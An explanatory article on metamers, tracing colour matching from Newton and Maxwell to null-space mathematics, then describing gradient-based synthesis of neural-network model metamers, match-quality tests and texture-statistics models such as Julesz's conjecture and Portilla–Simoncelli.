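# Metamer generation: finding different inputs that a model represents alike, and what they reveal

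## Colour matching and the idea of a metamer

Metamers are physically different inputs that produce the same response in a given system. The oldest examples are pairs of lights with different spectra that look identical to a person. In the nineteenth century, such pairs helped scientists work out how much information about a light's spectrum the eye keeps. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to artificial neural networks. They construct an image, sound or piece of text that a network represents almost exactly as it represents another, then examine how the two differ.

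### The matching experiment

The colour case rests on one experiment, in which an observer looks at a small disc with two halves. A test light fills one half, and a mixture of three fixed lights, the primaries (say a red, a green and a blue), fills the other. The observer adjusts the intensity of each primary until the two halves look the same. According to Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, an observer with normal colour vision can match a small patch of light of any spectral composition in this way.

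The result has two qualifications. First, the primaries must be chosen so that no mixture of two matches the third, because otherwise there are effectively only two primaries. Second, for almost every single-wavelength test light, the observer has to move one primary to the test side and match that combination with the other two. Experimenters record the moved primary as a negative amount to show that it was added to the test light.

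W. D. Wright followed this plan in the 1920s, and his measurements went into the international colour standard of 1931. Smith and Pokorny (2003), in *Color Matching and Color Discrimination*, report that he used primaries at 650, 530 and 460 nanometres and test lights from 410 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10 or 20. Each test wavelength yields three numbers, the amounts of the three primaries that match it.

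The observer judges only whether the two halves of the disc look the same, not what colour they are. Smith and Pokorny note that a match still holds when the experimenter puts a coloured surround around the disc, or has the observer look at a moderately bright coloured field beforehand. Both halves may then look different from before, but they still look the same as each other.

### How matches pointed to three receptors

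The observation is much older than Wright. Newton, in *New Theory about Light and Colors*, a letter of 1672, noted that a mixture of red and yellow makes orange, although the spectrum also contains an orange. The two look alike, but a prism splits the mixture into red and yellow and leaves the spectral orange unchanged. Newton later gave a rule for predicting mixtures, in which the colours of the spectrum are placed around a circle, each is weighted by its amount, and the centre of gravity gives the result. He offered no reasons for the rule. Maxwell, in *On the Theory of Compound Colours*, the 1860 paper that put colour matching on a quantitative footing, pointed out that the mathematics of Newton's rule implies three elements of colour.

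Painters and printers in the eighteenth century knew that three pigments would produce nearly any colour, and the astronomer Tobias Mayer turned their practice into a formal colour triangle in 1758. This seemed to conflict with Newton's continuous spectrum, and several people concluded that light itself must come in three kinds. *The evolution of concepts of color vision* (Lee, 2008) credits George Palmer, a glassmaker, with the first explicit proposal of three kinds of receptor in the retina, in 1775, though Palmer also kept the three kinds of light. Thomas Young attributed the number three to the eye alone, which allowed the spectrum to be continuous. In a lecture to the Royal Society in 1801, he argued that no point of the retina could hold an infinite number of particles, one for every possible vibration of light, so the number had to be small, for instance three.

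Heesen (2015) explains in *The Young-(Helmholtz)-Maxwell Theory of Color Vision* that Young wrongly assumed light of a single wavelength excites one receptor or two, never all three. On that assumption, spectral yellow excites the red and green receptors together, so a mixture of spectral red and spectral green should reproduce it. Hermann von Helmholtz tried the mixture in 1852, found that it was never as vivid as spectral yellow, and rejected the theory. In 1855 James Clerk Maxwell explained the same result by rejecting only the assumption. If every wavelength excites all three receptors to some degree, the red and green lights also excite the third receptor a little, and the mixture looks paler than spectral yellow. Helmholtz adopted this version in 1860 and showed how many other colour phenomena it could explain. Some historians think he reached it independently, but Heesen argues, I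 think persuasively, that he got it from Maxwell.

In 1853, Hermann Grassmann supplied the algebra needed to turn colour matches into measurements. Under the modern form of his laws, matches behave like equations. If two lights match, they still match after the experimenter doubles the intensity of both or adds the same third light to both, and either can replace the other in any mixture.

Maxwell matched colours using a long wooden box in which prisms and three adjustable slits mixed three parts of the spectrum beside a patch of white. The width of each slit gave the amount of that colour. In one session he found that 18.5 units of scarlet, 27 of green and 37 of blue matched the white. When he replaced the scarlet with orange, 16 units of orange, 21 of green and 37 of blue matched the same white. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 16 of orange = 18.5 of scarlet + 6 of green, a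 match he had not set up directly. He called such pairs "chromatically identical, but optically different".

Suppose the visual system retains only *n* numbers about a light's spectrum, each a weighted sum of the power at different wavelengths. Then *n* independent primaries can always reproduce those numbers, if negative amounts are allowed, but fewer generally cannot. Observers need three primaries, so *n* is three. This shows that the visual system reduces the spectrum to three numbers, but not where it does so. Maxwell's experiments strengthened the case that the reduction happens in the receptors, by showing that colour-blind observers make the matches one would expect if one of the three elements were missing.

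The word "metamer" came later. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, cite earlier work that traces its perceptual meaning to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Simoncelli, in *Probing sensory representations with metameric stimuli*, says the mechanism was verified in 1987, when Baylor, Nunn and Schnapf published recordings from primate cones, the receptors used in daylight. They held a single cone in a suction electrode and measured its current in response to light of different wavelengths. By then the three-number theory was more than a century old, and it had come almost entirely from asking people whether two patches looked the same.

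### The mathematics of a match

Divide the visible spectrum into bands and write a light as a vector **x**, with one entry for the power in each band. A cone's response depends on how many photons it absorbs. Wavelength affects the chance that it absorbs a photon, but once it has done so, the effect is the same whatever the wavelength. Brainard and Stockman give the name for this property, univariance. It means that each type of cone reduces the whole spectrum to one weighted sum. Put the three sets of weights into the rows of a matrix **S**, and the three responses are

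**r** = **Sx**.

Two lights **x** and **y** match when **Sx** = **Sy**, or equivalently when **S**(**x** − **y**) = 0. The vectors that a matrix sends to zero form its null space, so two lights match exactly when their difference lies in the null space of **S**. Wandell (2015) presents metamers this way, with the colour-matching functions as the rows of the matrix. The null space is large. A spectrum sampled from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10 has 31 entries, and three rows can constrain only three directions, so a light can change in the remaining 28 directions without affecting the cones.

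A toy eye with four bands and three receptors is small enough to check by hand. Light A is (2, 3, 2, 3) and light B is (3, 2, 3, 2).

| Receptor | Sensitivity in the four bands | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Third | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Second, altered | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

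The lights differ in every band, yet both produce receptor responses of (5, 5, 5). Their difference, B − A, is (1, −1, 1, −1). Each of the original receptors adds two neighbouring bands with equal weight, so the +1 and −1 in each pair cancel.

If the second receptor instead has the sensitivity in the last row, it counts the second band twice. The differences between the two lights no longer cancel, and the receptor responds to A with 8 and to the other light with 7, so the lights no longer match. The altered eye has its own metamers, however. It cannot distinguish A from (3, 2, 4, 1), since both give (5, 8, 5), but the original eye can, because it responds to the new light with (5, 6, 5). Whether two lights are metamers therefore depends on the system that receives them. Real observers differ less than these two eyes do. Smith and Pokorny trace the variation among Wright's observers partly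 to the light absorption of their receptors and partly to the lens and the macular pigment, which filter the light before it reaches the receptors.

Colour matching determines the null space of the matrix but not the individual receptor sensitivities. Replacing the first row of the toy eye's matrix with the sum of the first two, (1, 2, 1, 0), leaves every match intact, because the new three numbers can be converted into the old three and back. This is why Maxwell needed colour-blind observers to look for the three primary sensations. If a person simply lacks one receptor, any two lights that this person confuses but others can tell apart can differ only in their effect on the missing receptor.

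### Matching sets and chains of stages

The target is the input whose responses we want to match, and its matching set (in mathematics, a preimage) is the set of all inputs that produce the same responses. For light A in the original toy eye, the matching set contains every light of the form (2 + *t*, 3 − *t*, 2 + *t*, 3 − *t*). Power cannot be negative, so *t* runs from −2 to 3, and the set is a line segment from (0, 5, 0, 5) to (5, 0, 5, 0). An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the responses unchanged, which here means adding a multiple of (1, −1, 1, −1). Because the toy eye is linear, the same change works for every target, as long as no band goes below zero. In a nonlinear system, a change that has no effect on the responses to one target may clearly alter the responses to another.

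Later visual processing cannot undo a match made at the cones. If a stage gives the same output for two inputs, anything computed from that output alone is also the same for both. Suppose a second stage in the toy eye takes two differences, the first response minus the second and the second minus the third. Lights A and B both give (0, 0). So does (4, 6, 4, 6), a light twice as bright as A, even though its receptor responses, (10, 10, 10), differ from A's. The matching set is larger at the second stage, where it contains every light of the form (*a*, *b*, *a*, *b*), including those on the old line segment.

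Each matching set along a chain therefore contains the one before it and may be larger. Broderick and colleagues connect this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that says processing a signal cannot add information about its source. They point out that the argument still holds if later parts of the brain send feedback, as long as the feedback brings no extra information about the current image. It fails if a later stage has another route to the input. A connection that carries the original spectrum around the receptors would let the second stage separate A from B, so a "stage" has to include everything that the later computation receives.

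Colour matches show which differences a system discards, but they give no scale for the differences that remain. The toy eye gives (5, 5, 5) for A and (5, 6, 5) for the light (3, 2, 4, 1), but the matrix does not determine whether an observer would find that difference glaring or barely see it. That depends partly on how noisy the responses are. Broderick and colleagues describe the prediction of perceived differences between non-matching colours as a continuing effort, long after the matches themselves became an industrial standard. Matches also do not determine what a light looks like. The textbook chapter *Color* recalls the disappointment of a researcher named Land, who turned from the textbooks to his own experiments and found that matching data left many important questions about colour appearance unanswered. Appearance depends on the pattern of responses across the retina, while a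 match concerns the responses at one point.

### From eyes to neural networks

A neural network is a computer model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the last layer gives useful answers, such as the name of the object in a photograph. A stage is a point in the network where researchers read its responses, usually the output of a layer. The activations are the numbers that the units produce at that stage for a given input. A model metamer is an input designed to produce nearly the same activations as a chosen target input.

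The nesting argument applies unchanged to networks, but the null-space description does not. A function that turns both −3 and −7 into zero loses information in a way that depends on the input, so no single matrix describes what a deep stage discards. Researchers instead use the gradient of the mismatch to search step by step for a matching input, or they match only averages of the responses, as in work on visual texture.

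## Finding a matching input by gradient descent

For a linear system such as the cones, a little algebra produces a metamer directly. The *Conceptual Introduction* to plenoptic, a software library that generates test images from models of vision, gives an example. A few neural networks also allow a shortcut because their designers made them invertible, which means they can run backwards from output to input. To make a metamer for the class scores of such a network, a researcher keeps the scores, replaces the rest of the output and runs the network in reverse. According to *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), this gives an exact solution in one reverse pass, whereas the search on a standard image classifier takes thousands of small steps and gives only an approximate solution.

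Most networks are neither linear nor invertible, so researchers have to search for a matching input. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) started from random noise and changed it bit by bit until a network responded to it almost as it did to a chosen image or sound. This search is usually called synthesis. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied it to many more networks and published detailed settings.

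### The procedure

For an image, the search goes as follows.

1. Run the target through the trained network and record every activation at the chosen stage. Call this list of numbers *A*.
2. Make a starting image out of random noise.
3. Run the current image through the same network, record its activations *A′* at the same stage, and compute the loss, ‖*A* − *A′*‖ / ‖*A*‖.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would change if that value went up slightly.
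5. Change all the pixel values a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then go back to step 3.

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The loss is therefore a relative error. A loss of 0.1 means that the difference between the two sets of activations is a tenth as long as the target's activations. Dividing by ‖*A*‖ makes losses comparable between stages with large and small activations, and it doesn't change which images match.

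Synthesis uses the same kind of calculation as training a network, but it changes the input instead of the weights. The method works at any stage that the network reaches through differentiable operations. It needs no labels, so it also works for networks that do not classify anything.

Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps for every metamer in the 2023 study. They capped the length of each step at 1 for the first 3,000 steps, then halved the cap after every 3,000, so it was 1/128 for the last 3,000. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, which usually run from 0 to 1. A step of length 1, spread evenly across them, changes each value by about 0.0026, which is less than the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store.

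The starting values for images came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which looks like a faintly grainy grey square. For sounds, the mean was 0 and the standard deviation was 10⁻⁷, which is close to silence. Feather and colleagues chose noise so that the starting point would not favour any class of object. For images, the network's preprocessing subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation. They treated this step as part of the model, so they computed the gradient through it as well.

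Generating metamers this way is slow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) report in *model_metamers_pytorch*, the code that accompanies their study, that one image or sound takes between 5 minutes and 2 hours, depending on the network and the stage. The study used 400 target images, so generating a metamer of each for a single stage would take between 33 hours and 33 days if they were run one after another.

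### One unit worked by hand

A stage with one unit and two input numbers is enough to show what the search does. The unit computes ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂), where ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative values into zero. The target is (1, 1), which gives 1 + 2 = 3.

Half the squared error, ½(output − 3)², is an easier loss to work with by hand than the relative error, and it is zero at exactly the same inputs. While the unit is active, the gradient is the error (output − 3) multiplied by the unit's weights, (1, 2). Each update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the input. At the starting input (1, 0), the output is 1 and the error is −2, so the gradient is (−2, −4) and the input moves to (1.2, 0.4). The error halves at every step.

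| Step | Input | Output | Error | 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | (1.2, 0.4) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | (1.3, 0.6) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | (1.35, 0.7) | 2.75 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Limit | (1.4, 0.8) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The search approaches (1.4, 0.8), a metamer of (1, 1) for this unit. The last column, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, never changes because every update adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the input, which changes 2*x*₁ and *x*₂ by the same amount. The target's value in that column is 1, but the search does not move towards it because the unit's output does not depend on it. If the search starts from (0, 1) instead, where the value is −1, it approaches (0.2, 1.4), where the value is still −1.

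The target determines the features of a metamer that the stage responds to, and the starting input determines the rest. A search that starts from noise therefore leaves noise wherever the stage is insensitive, and one that starts from a photograph of a dog could leave parts of the dog.

Starting the search from similar inputs can give a misleadingly narrow sample of the matching set. In *Biasing optimization to find more informative model metamers*, Broderick, Herrera-Esposito and colleagues synthesised two metamers from independent patches of white noise, using a simple model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. The two looked the same. When they added a penalty for similarity between the two, the search found matches that differed visibly, for instance in the brightness of a face. The model was already invariant to these differences, but the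 standard search had not revealed them.

### Why the steps have to shrink

With half the squared error, the steps in the toy case became shorter by themselves, because the gradient shrinks along with the error. The loss in the actual procedure has no square. For the single unit it is |output − 3| / 3, whose slope is just as steep next to the solution as far away from it. (The 2023 paper describes its loss as a squared error, but the formula it gives is unsquared.)

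The study's code builds on a library called robustness, whose documentation page *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* shows the same unsquared loss. The page also shows that the library divides the gradient by its length and multiplies the result by the chosen step size, so the length of each step equals that step size, however good the match already is.

In the toy case, a step of length 1 changes the output by √5, or about 2.24. From (1, 0) the output rises from 1 to 3.24, overshooting the target. The next step returns it to 1, and the search keeps alternating between these two values. Halving the length makes the output alternate between 2.12 and 3.24. After seven halvings, each step changes the output by less than 0.018, and the relative error stays below 0.6 per cent. A real stage has thousands of units and the direction changes from step to step, so the search does not just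 alternate between two points, but long steps still prevent it from settling into a close match.

Other researchers use the same basic procedure with different settings. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) match several networks with one image by cycling through the networks, taking ten steps for each. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) simultaneously match the brain responses that a group of models predicts. They use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each pixel value according to its recent gradients.

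| Source | Loss | Steps | Step size | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feather and colleagues | Relative error | 24,000 | At most 1, halved every 3,000 steps | Noise around mid-grey |
| robustness (example) | Relative error | 10,000 | Always 1 | Noise around mid-grey |
| Lukas and colleagues | Relative error | 40,000 | Falls gradually from 1 to 0.005 | Slight noise around mid-grey |
| *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* | Mean squared error | 3,000 | Adam, rate 0.01 | Various images |
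| Ono and colleagues | Squared relative error | 800 | Adam, rate 0.01 | Noise around mid-grey |

The error left at the end of optimisation shows how good a match is. The number of steps is a poor guide, because the studies match different things with different optimisers.

### When the gradient is zero

If the toy search starts at (−1, 0), the weighted sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0. The error is −3, larger in magnitude than before, but a small change to either input leaves the sum negative and the output at 0. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and the search does not move.

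The same thing happens in real networks, on a larger scale. Feather and colleagues found it hard to match stages directly after a ReLU, because the starting noise left many units at zero. Those units had the wrong activations but contributed nothing to the gradient.

To fix this, they set the derivative of the ReLU at the matched stage to 1 for all inputs, including negative ones. In the toy case, the gradient at (−1, 0) becomes −3 × (1, 2) = (−3, −6), and the input moves to (−0.7, 0.6). The weighted sum there is 0.5, so the unit is active and the search can use the ordinary gradient. The search approaches (−0.2, 1.6), where the weighted sum is −0.2 + 3.2 = 3. The value of 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ stays at −2.

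The altered derivative affects only the direction of the steps. The unit still outputs 0 for a negative sum, and the loss still compares the true activations, so the change cannot make a bad match look good. It also adds no gradient from units that are correctly at zero, because the gradient multiplies the derivative by the error, which is zero for those units. ReLUs at earlier stages keep their normal derivative.

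A reviewer of the 2019 paper for NeurIPS (2019) asked why the search did not match the values before the ReLU. That would avoid the zero gradient but make the match stricter. Suppose the target is (−1, 0), with a sum of −1. After the ReLU, every input with a sum of zero or less matches it, which is half the plane. Before the ReLU, only inputs with a sum of exactly −1 match, and they form a line. The network's later layers receive only the value after the ReLU, so matching the earlier value would hide an invariance that the network has.

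### Counting the free directions

The toy search had one direction in which the input could change without affecting the output. In a real network, the number of such directions depends on the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each unit at the stage and a column for each input number. Each entry is the rate at which that unit's activation changes as that input number changes. The matrix's rank, *r*, is the number of independent ways small changes to the input can alter the activations.

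If the input has *n* numbers and the Jacobian has the same rank *r* everywhere near the target, the matching set there is a smooth surface with *n* − *r* dimensions. This follows from the constant rank theorem, a standard result in calculus. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) uses the theorem with the inputs fixed and the weights varying, whereas *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) applies it, as here, to a network's features as a function of the input.

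When the toy unit is active, its Jacobian is the single row (1, 2), which has rank 1. With two inputs, that leaves 2 − 1 = 1 free direction, (2, −1), because moving along it changes the weighted sum by 2 − 2 = 0. When the unit is inactive, the Jacobian is (0, 0), which has rank 0, so both directions are free. The number of free directions can therefore differ from one part of the input space to another. But within a region where no ReLU switches on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, so its Jacobian does not change.

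In a network of ordinary size, an image might have 150,528 values and the final layer 1,000 class scores. At least 149,528 directions are then free, because the Jacobian has 1,000 rows and its rank cannot exceed 1,000. An early layer may have more units than the image has values. Its Jacobian can then have rank *n*, which leaves no free directions, and the only match near the target is the target itself. This agrees with Feather and colleagues' finding that metamers from early stages often looked or sounded much like their targets.

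The Jacobian also explains why the finished metamer keeps part of its starting input. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the transpose of the Jacobian multiplied by the vector of errors, **J**ᵀ(*A′* − *A*). This gradient is perpendicular to every direction that **J** sends to zero, so no step moves along a direction that is currently free. In the toy case the free direction never changes, so the search preserves 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ exactly. In a deep network the free directions change with the input, so successive steps can alter parts of the image that the stage did not respond to at the start, and the metamer keeps those parts only approximately.

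The count of *n* − *r* has several limits:

- It is local. The matching set may have other pieces far from the target, and the theorem does not describe them.
- It assumes that the input can move freely. If both toy inputs had to lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values do, (1, 1) would be the only input that gives 3, even though the formula promises a free direction.
- Exact rank can be a poor guide to sensitivity. A Jacobian may have full rank and still barely respond in some directions. *Learning to Compress* (2024) therefore counts only singular values, the strengths of a matrix's independent responses, that exceed a threshold.

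The last limit matters most for synthesis, which never reaches an exact match and so cannot distinguish a free direction from a very weak one. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) derives computer-checkable conditions for whether the matching set of one ReLU layer is a single point, finite or infinite. It also reports that a network was very robust to changes in many input directions, which made its inverse highly unstable, so a tiny change in the output could correspond to a large change in the input.

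### Skip connections and the choice of stage

As with the cones, a match at one stage carries over to later stages only if they receive no other input. Many networks break this condition inside their blocks. For example, ResNet50, an image classifier that Feather and colleagues tested, has skip connections, which carry a block's input around its layers and add it to their output.

If the toy unit has a skip connection for *x*₁, the block's output is *x*₁ + ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂). The target (1, 1) gives 1 + 3 = 4. The earlier metamer, (1.4, 0.8), still gives 3 at the ReLU, but the block outputs 1.4 + 3 = 4.4. The skip connection carries the difference in *x*₁ past the matched unit, so every later layer can respond to it.

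Matching the sum solves the problem. The input (0.5, 1.5) gives 0.5 + 3.5 = 4, the same as the target, although the unit inside the block now outputs 3.5 instead of 3. In networks with skip connections, Feather and colleagues therefore made metamers only at stages where all the branches have rejoined, so that the match extends to all later stages and to the network's final decision. A match inside a branch would show that the branch treats the inputs alike, but not that the network as a whole discards the difference between them.

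### Deciding whether the match succeeded

The search may stop at a poor match even though a perfect match, the target itself, exists. This can happen because the loss is non-convex, so it can have several separate valleys and flat stretches. Feather and colleagues therefore tested every metamer before showing it to anyone.

They compared the activations of the metamer and the target by three measures. Pearson correlation (they used its square) shows how closely one set of activations follows a straight-line function of the other. Spearman correlation does the same for the ranks of the activations, from lowest to highest. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the size of the target's activations with the size of the error, in decibels:

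SNR = 10 log₁₀ ( Σ*A*² / Σ(*A* − *A′*)² ) = −20 log₁₀ ( ‖*A* − *A′*‖ / ‖*A*‖ ).

The decibel value contains the same information as the loss. A relative error of 10 per cent corresponds to 20 decibels, and 1 per cent to 40. Each halving of the error adds about 6 decibels.

Any one of these measures can miss a bad match, as three invented cases show.

| Target's activations | Candidate's activations | Pearson, squared | Spearman | SNR |
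|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 dB |
| 100, 101, 102 | 101, 100, 101 | 0 | 0 | 40 dB |
| 1, 2, 3, 1000 | 3, 2, 1, 1000 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 51 dB |

In the first row the candidate's activations are twice as large as they should be, but correlation is unaffected by scale. In the second row all the activations are large and similar, so the relative error is only 1 per cent even though the pattern across units is wrong. In the last row one very active unit dominates both the Pearson correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio, so the errors in two of the other three units show up only in the ranks.

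To decide what counted as a high value, Feather and colleagues computed the same measures for 1,000,000 random pairs of images or sounds from the training data. They excluded any metamer that did not fall outside the range of these chance values on all three measures. For HMAX, an older model of the visual system, they used only the signal-to-noise ratio. The test is more demanding than it may sound because some random pairs are alike. The image networks learned from a dataset with 1,000 categories, so if the categories are about equally common, roughly a thousand of the pairs show the same kind of object. But the test only sets a minimum, so a mediocre match can pass at a stage where random pairs are very dissimilar.

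The second requirement was that the network give the metamer and the target the same label, out of 16 categories for images or 794 for sounds (793 words and a "null" label). An exact match would guarantee this, but an approximate one could leave an error large enough to change the label. Feather and colleagues trained a classifier for networks that lacked one. Very few metamers met the first requirement but failed the second, and Feather and colleagues suggest that later studies could omit the second.

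Another of the NeurIPS reviewers objected in 2019 that some of the activations correlated only about 0.9 with the target's, so these stimuli were not really metamers. Deeper layers also seemed harder to match, the reviewer wrote, so imperfect optimisation might explain part of the results there. A correlation of 0.9 is weaker than it sounds. If the activations average zero, it implies a relative error of at least 44 per cent, or a signal-to-noise ratio of at most about 7 decibels. The reviewer softened the objection after the authors replied that earlier papers had not reported how closely their images matched.

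The 2023 study answers the objection better, because its correlations were generally close to 1 and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. More recently, Ono and colleagues reported the remaining error directly. Their median losses ranged from 0.000037 to 0.000175 across conditions. The loss is squared, so these figures correspond to relative errors of about 0.6 to 1.3 per cent, or 44 to 38 decibels. In the worst condition, one metamer in twenty had a loss above 0.00176, a relative error of more than 4 per cent. The losses are averaged over all the models in a group, so the match may be worse for an individual model.

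## Matching averages instead of every response: textures and sounds

The searches described so far match every activation at a stage, including where in the image or when in the sound it occurs. For some inputs, people perceive a likeness without nearly so close a match. Photographs of two patches of the same gravel path differ at almost every pixel, and so do the activations they produce, but people see the same gravel in both. Researchers can instead average the responses over the whole image or sound and match only the averages.

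Averaging adds one more stage to the end of the chain, so all the inputs that matched before still match, and usually far more do. The choice of averages is a theory of what perception keeps. This theory applies best to textures, which are images or sounds made of many similar elements and roughly the same throughout, such as gravel, fur or rain. It fails if two inputs with equal averages look or sound like different textures. For scenes that vary from place to place, researchers average within many local regions instead.

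### Julesz's conjecture

Béla Julesz of Bell Laboratories began this line of research in 1962. According to Liu and Wang (2002), he spent his life pursuing a theory of texture comparable to the three-receptor theory of colour. Such a theory would list the few measurements that determine which textures look alike.

Julesz started with the statistics of pixels. The order of a statistic is the number of pixels considered together (Kingdom, Hayes and Field, 2001). First-order statistics give the share of pixels at each grey level. Second-order statistics give, for every distance and direction, how often each pair of grey levels occurs that far apart. Third-order statistics do the same for triplets. Julesz conjectured that textures with equal statistics up to some order look the same at a glance, and in 1973 he and three colleagues proposed that second order was enough.

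Julesz himself helped to refute this in *Visual discrimination of textures with identical third-order statistics* (Julesz, Gilbert and Victor, 1978), which presented random textures whose statistics match even for triplets but which people tell apart effortlessly. The best-known examples are the "even" and "odd" textures, which a few coin tosses can generate.

In the even texture, white counts as +1 and black as −1. A separate coin toss gives each row and each column a sign, and each pixel is its row's sign times its column's sign. In any 2 by 2 square of pixels, each row sign and each column sign appears twice, so the four pixels multiply to +1 and the number of black pixels is even. The odd texture starts the same way, but then every pixel whose row and column numbers are both odd switches color. Each 2 by 2 square contains exactly one such pixel, so its number of black pixels becomes odd.

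Up to third order, both textures have the same statistics as independent coin tosses. The product of any three pixels contains three row signs, so at least one row sign appears an odd number of times and makes the product average zero. The product of two different pixels also averages zero, because they differ in row or column. The textures differ only in groups of four or more pixels, but the difference is easy to see. In the even texture, every row is either a copy of the top row or its negative, so vertical edges run through the whole image. In the odd texture, no vertical edge is more than one pixel long. Julesz and colleagues attributed people's ability to tell the textures apart to local "granularity".

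Julesz (1981) then replaced the conjecture in *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons*, arguing that people tell textures apart at a glance by conspicuous local features called textons. *Micropattern properties and presentation conditions influencing visual texture discrimination* lists elongated blobs, the free ends of lines, and line crossings as the three classes of texton. The theory depends on the density of each texton, so it still relies on averages, but of features instead of pixel combinations.

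### When the statistics fix the whole image

The even and odd textures have equal statistics only on average, over all the images that the coin tosses could produce. In 1981 André Gagalowicz objected that an observer sees a single image, whose pair counts can be far from that average. He made new pairs of textures whose individual images had nearly equal pair counts at the limited set of distances he checked, and people could still easily tell them apart. This left open whether two different images could have exactly equal pair counts.

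Two different finite images made of discrete pixels cannot have the same complete dipole histogram, as Chubb and Yellott (2000) proved in *Every discrete, finite image is uniquely determined by its dipole histogram*. A dipole is a pair of pixel colours together with the horizontal and vertical displacement from one pixel to the other. The dipole histogram counts how many times each dipole occurs in the image.

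One of their proofs is short enough to illustrate with a row of four pixels, (1, 0, 1, 1). For each displacement, we add up the left-hand values across all pairs of pixels that far apart.

| Displacement | Pixels that can be on the left of a pair | Sum of their values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The first | 1 |
| 2 | The first two | 1 |
| 1 | The first three | 2 |
| 0 | All four | 3 |

The first sum equals the first pixel, and the increases from one sum to the next equal the other pixels, which are 0, 1 and 1. For an image with several rows, Chubb and Yellott join the rows end to end and apply the same argument. They also show that displacements of up to about half the image's width and height are enough.

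The histogram contains no positions, so the proof has to recover them using the image's border, which limits where a long pair can start. If pairs could wrap around from one edge to the opposite one, the four sums would all be equal and a shifted copy of the image would have the same histogram. The border rules out shifted copies too, which makes this theorem stronger than Yellott's earlier one in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture* (1993), that third-order statistics determine a finite image except for its position.

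If the conjecture requires exactly equal pair counts in two finite images, it is trivially true, because the two images must be identical. It is a substantive claim only if it concerns averages over many possible images, which the even and odd textures refute, or approximate equality, which Gagalowicz's pairs refute. Chubb and Yellott doubted that their theorem helps much in understanding vision. For all but the tiniest images, the histogram has far more entries than the image has pixels, and it involves distances that they considered much too long for a biological system. The theorem does matter for synthesis, because it shows that a sufficiently rich set of averages leaves no metamers at all, so a useful texture model has to leave most of the image unconstrained.

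### Averages of filter responses

The next models averaged the outputs of filters, which respond to local patterns such as a vertical edge of a certain width. In 1995 David Heeger and James Bergen started from noise and repeatedly adjusted it until the histogram of each filter's responses matched that of a target texture. *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) added measurements of how the responses of different filters vary together.

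They first split the image with a steerable pyramid, a set of filters that separates it by scale and orientation. The pyramid sets aside the finest detail, then sorts the next finest into four orientations and halves the resolution of what is left. It repeats the sorting and halving for four scales in all, which gives 16 oriented bands plus the finest detail and a blurred remainder. Each response in an oriented band is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the local pattern and whose phase gives its type. A phase of 0 means a white line on a dark background, π means a dark line on a light one, and π/2 or −π/2 means an edge.

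The model keeps 710 averages from these bands and from the pixels, in four groups.

| Group | Number | What it records | Result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal statistics | 17 | Distribution of grey levels in the image and in blurred copies | Synthesis fails for some textures |
| Raw correlations | 125 | Similarity of the blurred copies to slightly shifted versions of themselves | Periodic patterns and long-range order disappear |
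| Magnitude correlations | 472 | Whether strong responses occur together at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales | High contrast no longer follows lines and edges |
| Phase statistics | 96 | How the phase at one scale relates to the phase at the next | Shaded surfaces look flatter and shadows lose their structure |

To compute the phase statistics, Portilla and Simoncelli double the phase at the coarser of two neighboring scales before correlating them. Across an edge or a line, phase changes twice as fast at the finer scale, so a plain correlation would miss the relationship.

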